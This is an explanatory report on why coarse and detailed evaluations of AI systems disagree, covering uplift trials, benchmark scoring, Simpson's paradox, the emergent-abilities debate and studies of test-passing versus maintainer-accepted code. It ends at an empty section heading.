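# When coarse and detailed tests of AI systems disagree, and how to tell which to trust

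## Coarse and detailed tests, and the ways they can disagree

Developers, buyers and regulators rely on evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or what it does for its users. Two evaluations of much the same technology can point in different directions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with chatbots were about four times more accurate on computer-based biology problems than beginners with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory, using chatbots of about the same generation. There, 5.2% of the beginners with chatbots finished the core procedure, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

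The two teams set different tasks and scored them differently, so both results may well be right. A coarse test keeps little information about performance. It may record only a pass or a fail, average many cases together, simplify the conditions, or test only part of the system people will use. A detailed test keeps more, but it is not necessarily more accurate. It can be small, noisy or biased, or answer a question that nobody needed answered. Which result deserves more trust depends on the target quantity, which is what the evaluator wants to know about the world, such as whether people make better decisions with the system than without it.

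### The usual kinds of test

Most published scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models to compare them. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, has 198 science questions with four possible answers each. A program called an automatic grader usually scores the answers, without human judgement. For multiple-choice questions, it only has to find the letter the model chose. For coding tasks, it runs the model's program against a set of checks. For free text, the grader is often a second language model (the kind of AI that powers chatbots).

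Automated scoring is widely used because it is cheap and consistent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every objective. Choosing to automate also steers evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide therefore asks evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the problem with a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it had found a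 loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

Benchmarks measure capability. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, distinguish them from impact evaluations, which treat the AI system's help as an intervention and measure its effect on people. Impact evaluations usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use. Both biology teams measured uplift over ordinary internet access, and a comparison with no help at all would have given a different number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word presumes an improvement, though uplift can be zero or negative, and recommends specifying the system, outcome, population and alternative each time.

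The standard way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns people or tasks to work with or without the AI system and compares the outcomes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each programming task. Random assignment keeps the tasks done with AI from being systematically easier than those done without it, but a trial can still be too small to show much.

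### Four ways a test can be coarse

A score with few grades hides differences within each grade. Under a pass-or-fail rule, a program that fails one check out of fifty gets the same zero as a program that fails all fifty. The rule for combining repeated attempts matters as much. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. With more attempts, the two figures approach 100% and 0%, even though the model has not changed. Anthropic suggests using the "at least once" figure for tools where one success is enough and the "every time" figure for products that customers expect to behave consistently.

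Averaging over unlike cases hides where the failures are. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* gives an example in which a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question again, but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic questions, the results varied less from question to question and more from one attempt to the next. Asking again would probably help a user more with the logic questions than with the table questions, but the 83% average doesn't show this.

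Simplified test conditions leave out parts of the job. Becker and colleagues complain that the coding tasks in earlier experiments were mostly self-contained and needed little knowledge of an existing project, which made them quick to run in large numbers but hard to generalise from. A test that allows only one question and one answer also leaves out what a person would have learned by asking a follow-up.

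The last kind of coarseness comes from testing the model without its users or its tools. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, works through software called a scaffold, which supplies its instructions and tools. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold can change scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and practice to get a model's best performance, and a test with poor elicitation can badly underrate a model. Leaving out the users can make a test overrate what people can do with the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than the beginners who were using them, so the models' solo scores overstated what those beginners could achieve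 with them.

### Why detail and realism differ

A test can be detailed without being realistic. Restoring the users, tools and working conditions makes a test both more detailed and more realistic. But scoring it with more grades, or splitting an average into categories, adds detail without making the tasks more realistic. An examiner could mark an artificial exam question against thirty criteria and still learn little about how the model performs at work.

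A realistic test can also have a very coarse score. The laboratory trial had people work at lab benches for eight weeks, and its main outcome was a yes or no on whether each participant completed the core procedure. A more detailed score does not guarantee that a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls construct validity, or that its results carry over to real conditions, which the network calls external validity.

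### Disagreement in level, order and sign

Two tests disagree in level when they differ on the size of a result, as when one scores a model at 80% and the other at 50%. They disagree in order when they differ on which system is better. They disagree in sign when they differ on whether an effect is positive or negative. In Becker and colleagues' trial, for example, programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but their logged times were 19% longer with AI.

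How much a disagreement in level matters depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two models can tolerate it as long as both tests rank the same model first, but a regulator who acts when a score crosses a fixed threshold cannot.

Before asking why two tests disagree, an evaluator has to check whether they really do, because any estimate from a limited number of people or tasks carries some chance error. Researchers usually express this error as a 95% interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. More exactly, if researchers repeated a study many times and the assumptions of their analysis held, 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. Bayesian studies report a similar range, called a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the study's assumptions hold, including a further one about which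 effect sizes were plausible beforehand.

Two estimates can therefore have opposite signs and still be compatible if their intervals overlap. In Hong and colleagues' study, the success rate for completing the core procedure was 0.79 times as high with chatbots as without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That estimate is based on four successes with chatbots and five without. A pooled analysis across the laboratory tasks estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The first estimate suggests that chatbots lowered the success rate and the second that they raised it, but each interval contains the other estimate, and both contain 1, the ratio for no effect.

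Whether two intervals overlap is only a rough guide to whether the results differ. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) give an example where it misleads in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. One study estimates an effect of 3, with an interval from 1.04 to 4.96, and another estimates 12, with an interval from 4.16 to 19.84. The intervals overlap, but the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) are 1 and 4, so the difference of 9 has a standard error of √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. If the two true effects were equal, a difference at least that far from zero would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. It is safer to estimate the difference and put an interval around it. If one study's interval contains the other's estimate, the difference will not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, provided that both intervals rest on the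 same assumptions.

The same paper warns against a related error: declaring a conflict because one study reached statistical significance and the other did not. Suppose two trials both find an effect of 3, with standard errors of 1 and 2. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the trials don't conflict, because their estimates are the same.

Benchmarks have chance error too. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and settings, and the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Those differences were not statistically significant because the benchmark has only 198 questions. A single run that scores 77% has a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 83%. The interval's width also depends on what is being estimated. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The second is more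 uncertain, so its interval is wider, and a clear difference between two models on the benchmark's own questions can become unclear when generalized to similar ones.

### How an average can reverse an order

Two summaries can conflict even without chance error, because an average of exact numbers can still put two models in the wrong order. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks, some easy and some hard.

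| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All tasks | 78 of 100 (78%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Model B does better than model A on both easy and hard tasks but trails it by 27 points overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, a name that *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces to Blyth in 1972. A model's overall score is the average of its success rates on easy and hard tasks, weighted by the share of each. Easy tasks made up 80% of model A's mix but only 20% of model B's. If model A had faced B's mix, it would have scored 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%, or 42%. The harder mix therefore lowers the score by 36 points, from 78% to 42%, and B's higher success rates raise it by 9, to 51%.

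A can lead overall only if the two models are tested on different mixes of tasks. If both take the same test, and a fraction *s* of its tasks are easy, B leads by 5*s* + 10(1 − *s*) percentage points, which is always between 5 and 10. No shared weighting of the two categories can put A ahead, because B wins in both.

When two models take the same test, the order of their average scores can change only if the tasks are weighted differently and each model does better on some of them. Suppose model C gets 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones right, while model D gets 80% and 50%. C has the higher average when easy tasks get more than two thirds of the weight, and D does when they get less. Either order can be correct, so the evaluator has to decide how much easy and hard tasks should count for the purpose at hand.

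Overall scores on real benchmarks depend on how much weight each subject gets. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) covers 19 language-model benchmarks. Removing some items from over-represented subjects changed the overall scores substantially where performance was uneven across subjects, and much less where it was even. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that models change rank when evaluators sample a benchmark's categories differently, and that models with similar averages can have quite different strengths.

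The full paradox requires systems to have different mixes of tasks, which is normal once AI systems are in use, because people give different systems different work. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, examined 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers can accept or reject. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look good overall. Devin, another agent, had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI's Codex (61.6% to 77.9%) but a higher rate on changes to software tests (64.7% to 59.6%). The difference on tests did not pass the team's significance threshold and may be due to chance.

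*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reversal in a study of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers accepted 53.8% of the requests with a line crediting a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of the rest, so human involvement appeared to do harm. Within four of the five agents, however, the credited requests were accepted more often, by 41 percentage points for Copilot and 33.5 for Devin. The overall rates reversed this pattern because Codex, which produced 65% of all the requests and had a high acceptance rate, almost never added the credit line.

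### The case for finer reporting, and its limits

The best-known argument for breaking down averages is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a short article in *Science*. It opens with a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The same program would score much higher if tested only on light-skinned faces. Burnell and colleagues also objected to the unnoticed weights in a plain average. For example, BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, counted a task on understanding sports as much as a task on causal reasoning in its overall score.

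Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break scores down by the features likely to affect performance, to explain how they had aggregated them, and to publish the result for every test item. They cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. Item-level results let others break the scores down differently later. They can also expose a system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason, such as an image classifier that had learned to recognise watermarks and backgrounds instead of ships and horses.

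According to the article, labelling every item takes work, and small subsets of the data can show patterns by chance. Its recommendations therefore include using large and varied test sets, correcting for multiple comparisons, and choosing the important features in advance where possible.

A breakdown that seems to correct a misleading pooled figure can itself be misleading, as Yu and colleagues' split by agent was. When they compared pull requests within the same software project, Devin's advantage for credited requests shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's was still 36 points, but many of its uncredited requests were unfinished drafts containing a single saved change. Among requests with more than one saved change, the advantage fell to 4.8 points. Chance could easily produce that difference, but only 38 uncredited Copilot requests remained, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

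Sometimes the aggregate is the better guide. A manager who wants to know how many of last month's pull requests were merged needs the total, whatever the mix of work. To decide which agent should get next month's bug fixes, the same manager would need each agent's merge rate on bug fixes.

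## Sudden or gradual gains: all-or-nothing and partial-credit scoring

Two scores for a model can disagree even when they are based on the same answers. An all-or-nothing rule gives credit only for a complete and correct answer, while a partial-credit rule also gives credit for the parts that are right. Researchers have argued since 2022 over what the two kinds of score show about how language models improve as they get larger.

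### The reported jumps

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Its training loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss falls steadily as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and training data, so developers can forecast it well. Performance on particular tasks is harder to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. If abilities arrive this way, tests on small models give little warning of what a larger one will do, including anything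 dangerous.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their accuracy stayed close to chance. But they thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, because some of the jumps were on multiple-choice questions, which have no partly correct answers. On three tasks with written answers, the jumps also remained under scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for overlap with a reference answer.

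### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has *L* steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happens on the others. It gets the first two right with probability *p* × *p*, and all of them with probability *p*^*L*. A partial-credit rule that counts the wrong steps gives *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For an answer with ten steps, the two rules give:

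| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

An extra percentage point of step accuracy raises the success rate more when accuracy is already high. The gain is roughly *Lp*^(*L*−1) points, which for ten steps is about 0.02 points when *p* is 50%, 1.3 when it is 80% and 9 when it is 99%.

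Still, *p*^*L* is a smooth curve. It looks like a jump when the test is small or the models are few. At 50% step accuracy, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so a test with 100 questions will show no successes about 91% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models to work with, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so steady growth between those two sizes would look like a single jump.

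Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model only has to pick one option. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. With two options, a model goes from no credit to full credit when the probability it assigns to the right one rises from 49% to 51%.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to change, add or delete to get the right answer, and the improvement became gradual. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy.

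"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed BIG-bench and found that at most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two rules, multiple-choice grading and exact match. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because commonly used rules will account for many of the jumps whatever causes them. A more direct check used LaMDA's answers to multiple-choice tasks with reported jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest).

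In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them. One family of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result from models that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a sequence correctly.

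The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. Schaeffer and colleagues also offered an explanation for the BLEU and ROUGE results. Both scores give partial credit, but in their simulations both changed sharply with small changes in the error rate. They did not claim that language models never gain abilities suddenly.

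### Where the formula fails

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real steps are not independent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that tasks also vary in difficulty, which a mean pass rate doesn't show. Because of this variation, a model with lower step accuracy can complete more tasks. Suppose model A gets 90% of steps right on every ten-step task, while model B gets every step right on half the tasks and 76% of steps right on the other half. Model A has the better step accuracy, 90% to 88%. But if the steps within each task are independent, A completes 35% of the tasks and B completes 53%. Raising B's average step accuracy to the tenth power would have predicted only 28%.

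Errors can also cluster within a task. If one misunderstanding spoils every later step, the wrong steps are concentrated in a few answers, and more of the other answers are entirely correct. In the extreme case, where all the steps succeed or fail together, the chance of an entirely correct answer is *p*, the same as for a single step.

The assumption matters more as tasks get longer. Under the formula, a model has an even chance of finishing a task with ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. It also reports that real models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, and that they may correct their own mistakes. If accuracy falls during a long task, the formula overestimates the model's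 chance of finishing, while self-correction makes the estimate too low.

Safety testers have relied on multiplication of this kind. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues divided tasks into milestones and started the model from a prepared position at each one. On a task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues put the upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task at less than 1 in 2,700. The limit is that low mostly because of the multiplication. With the same statistical method, ten failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper limit of nearly 30%. The prepared positions may not resemble those a model reaches by itself, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate success on the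 full task.

### When only the complete answer counts

Defenders of emergence replied that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. In Jason Wei's view, as Niroula relays it in an online note, exactness matters in arithmetic. Someone who asks for 250 + 130 wants 380. Edit distance scores 381 and 980 equally because each has one wrong digit, although 381 is off by 1 and 980 is off by 600. Similarly, an attacker who needs a working program to break into a computer may get nothing from one that is 90% correct. Partial success would matter more if the attacker could supply the missing part.

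Researchers also disagree about prediction. A smooth curve that they find after seeing the large model's results explains those results, but it counts as a forecast only if they could have picked the right measure beforehand. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the critique did not explain how to predict which measures would jump, or when, so the abilities were still unpredictable in that sense. Wei also argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the abilities are notable partly because they are hard to predict from smaller models.

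### Jumps that survive smooth scoring

Some later experiments found abrupt changes that a gentler scoring rule did not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of tasks. Performance on eight sets improved from the start. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes much smaller models of different sizes that also mostly changed abruptly at similar losses.

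Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with smooth measures, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the models reached the threshold, but only because they became less confident in wrong answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75, and the models did no better than that until their loss fell below the threshold. A smooth improvement in the Brier score, like the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, therefore does not prove that a model is learning the task unless the score is also better than the score for guessing.

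Other jumps may come from chance in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data. On an addition task, runs at many model sizes split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump.

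The split also appeared in a larger language model, Qwen2.5, after Zhao and colleagues reset part of it and retrained it 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training data, runs of the version with half a billion parameters scored either near 0% on the exam or at least 25% (the score for guessing). The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher. The two groups of runs remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule had not created them. However, the runs near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so the jump partly reflected learning how to take the test.

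### Whether partial credit predicts complete success

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the 2023 critique, later helped to show that a smooth score is not enough for forecasting. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely the score on each question tracked the compute used in training. On a benchmark of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written. That share fell to about 40% when the score was the probability of the right answer relative to the other options offered. Switching to the Brier score made almost no further difference, and switching to accuracy weakened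 the correlation again.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and each wrong one 5%, while a larger model gives the right option 20% but one of the wrong ones 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option twice the probability that the small model did.

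Forecasts of task performance from training loss have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple, predictable curve on only 18 (39%). On others, it jumped, got worse as the loss fell, or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing this literature, concludes that carefully chosen measures can reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

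*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. They measured how well a model predicted each successive token of a solution written by an expert, usually a stronger model. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. They used data from the first 80,000 steps of training to forecast one model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

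Patel and colleagues chose their measure for each benchmark using only early training results, which avoids the objection that they chose it after seeing the final results. But their method was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks, and no single measure worked best on all of them. They also made forecasts for only one model and did not test agents on long tasks, where the gap between partial and complete success can be widest.

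### Two curves for two questions

Both curves can therefore be correct. In the GPT-3 arithmetic results, edit distance measures how close the models' answers were to the right number, and accuracy measures how often a user would have received exactly that number. Using either measure to estimate the other requires evidence about how errors cluster, or a forecasting method that has worked on similar tasks.

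Benchmark designers now choose scoring rules according to what they want to know. *StructureClaw* (2026), a structural engineering benchmark, gives an attempt credit only if it passes every required check, but keeps the results of the individual checks for diagnosis. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents that gather and present information from the web, calls complete success alone too coarse a measure for such difficult tasks and adds three partial scores. An agent that gets every step right at one of two checkpoints and half the steps right at the other scores 0 for complete success, 50% under a rule that counts finished checkpoints, and 75% under one that averages the share of correct steps at each checkpoint.

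Step-by-step results can also change the explanation for a failure, which is one reason to record them even in a trial with a pass-or-fail outcome, as was done in the laboratory biology trial. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examined AI agents on long computer-security tasks, one of which tested whether an agent could reuse information it had obtained earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low final success rate on this task, and the checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to get the information, so the low rate did not show that it was bad at reusing it. The rate was still an accurate measure of how often it finished the task.

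## Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

An all-or-nothing score can still be too high if it leaves out things that matter. Software maintainers, for example, want more from a change than passing every test. Two studies have compared these standards directly, and in both, many changes that passed the tests were not ready to use.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, which is a bug report or request, from the code-hosting site GitHub that a developer later resolved. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and then edits the code. A grader runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the developer's fix, so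 it checks whether the model solved the problem. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can miss errors in other people's fixes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The developer's test checks only the output of one function, so a change that fixes that function passes even if it omits a necessary fix to the code that processes web addresses.

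A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change (add it to the project) also looks at things that tests rarely cover. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists several: whether the change follows the project's formatting rules, includes useful tests of its own, leaves unrelated code alone, and will be easy for others to read and modify. In one task, the model had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the right text, but if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each long warning would go to the new place.

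### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

The first of the two comparisons is METR's *Research Update* of August 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, took 18 issues from its trial with experienced programmers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them, then ran the tests the human developers had written.

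The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then picked one attempt per task at random and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. They had time to review 15 attempts, and none met that standard.

Comparing 38% with zero overstates the gap somewhat, because only 4 of the 15 reviewed changes (27%) had passed the tests. Zero out of 15 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 22%. For changes that pass the tests, the upper limit is about 60%, because METR reviewed only four of them. METR's original chart gave the zero a confidence interval of zero width, an error METR later corrected.

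The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem and found at least three in every change.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests | Changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

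Changes that passed the tests were much more likely to get the main functionality right. They did about as badly as the failing changes on the other four problems, although four passing changes are too few to be sure. One passing change added a function for cutting up text that contains emoji and other compound characters. It did exactly what the developer's version did, but it was longer, repeated some checks unnecessarily and did not use an existing function that would have done part of the work. The agent had also written too few tests and inadequate documentation.

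METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix that change. The four changes that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses, which METR's staff made by comparing the agent's work with the human version, but they suggest that some of the changes METR counted as failures were mostly finished.

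Both projects are large and have strict standards, so the agent might have done better on code where documentation and formatting matter less. The reviewers worked for METR, not for the two projects, and knew that an AI had written the code.

### The blinded review of 2026

METR (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes from runs that Epoch AI had already done. The changes covered 95 issues, about a fifth of the benchmark, and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

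METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed from the style, or recognised a human change that their own project had merged years before. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They could not run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. They also ignored missing tests, because nobody had properly prompted the agents to write them. Ignoring missing tests made the review more lenient than the 2025 one, in which all four of the changes that passed had too few tests.

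The main analysis used only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected all the others.

### Correcting for noise in the reviews

Maintainers disagree with each other, and some will reject good work. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. They judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that most of the rejections were over minor problems.

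METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the issues, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

Before the correction, models' test scores averaged 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57.6% of issues and that maintainers accepted its changes on about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the correction. On the corrected figures, a little over 40% of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. METR itself gives the share as roughly half.

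Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would have a true rate of (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, instead of 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 changes, and METR's standard errors don't include that uncertainty. A 95% interval for it runs from roughly 55% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. There is a gap whichever correction is used, though its size depends a good deal on the correction.

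METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' corrected scores were still about half their test scores, so the gap did not come mainly from maintainers rejecting changes that were nearly ready.

### Whether the gap is growing

Newer models did better by both standards, but their test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their acceptance rate. The evidence for this difference in growth is much weaker than the evidence for the gap between the two. The estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20, and it depends heavily on which models and projects METR included.

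| Results included | Average gap in points (standard error) | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

"Leading models" here are those that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls the overall result only weak evidence of slower progress, and a sample of five models could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

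The two standards may also rank the models differently. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Judged by the tests, GPT-5 came second of the five models at 39 minutes, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 35 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 31. Judged by the maintainers' decisions, it tied for last at 2 minutes, while Opus 4 had 4 minutes and 3.7 Sonnet had 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first either way, but its horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8. METR warns that these figures are unstable because the range of task lengths in SWE-bench Verified is too narrow to estimate them well. GPT-5's lower rank is still consistent with the reasons the maintainers gave, which showed it to be considerably weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

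### What one attempt leaves out

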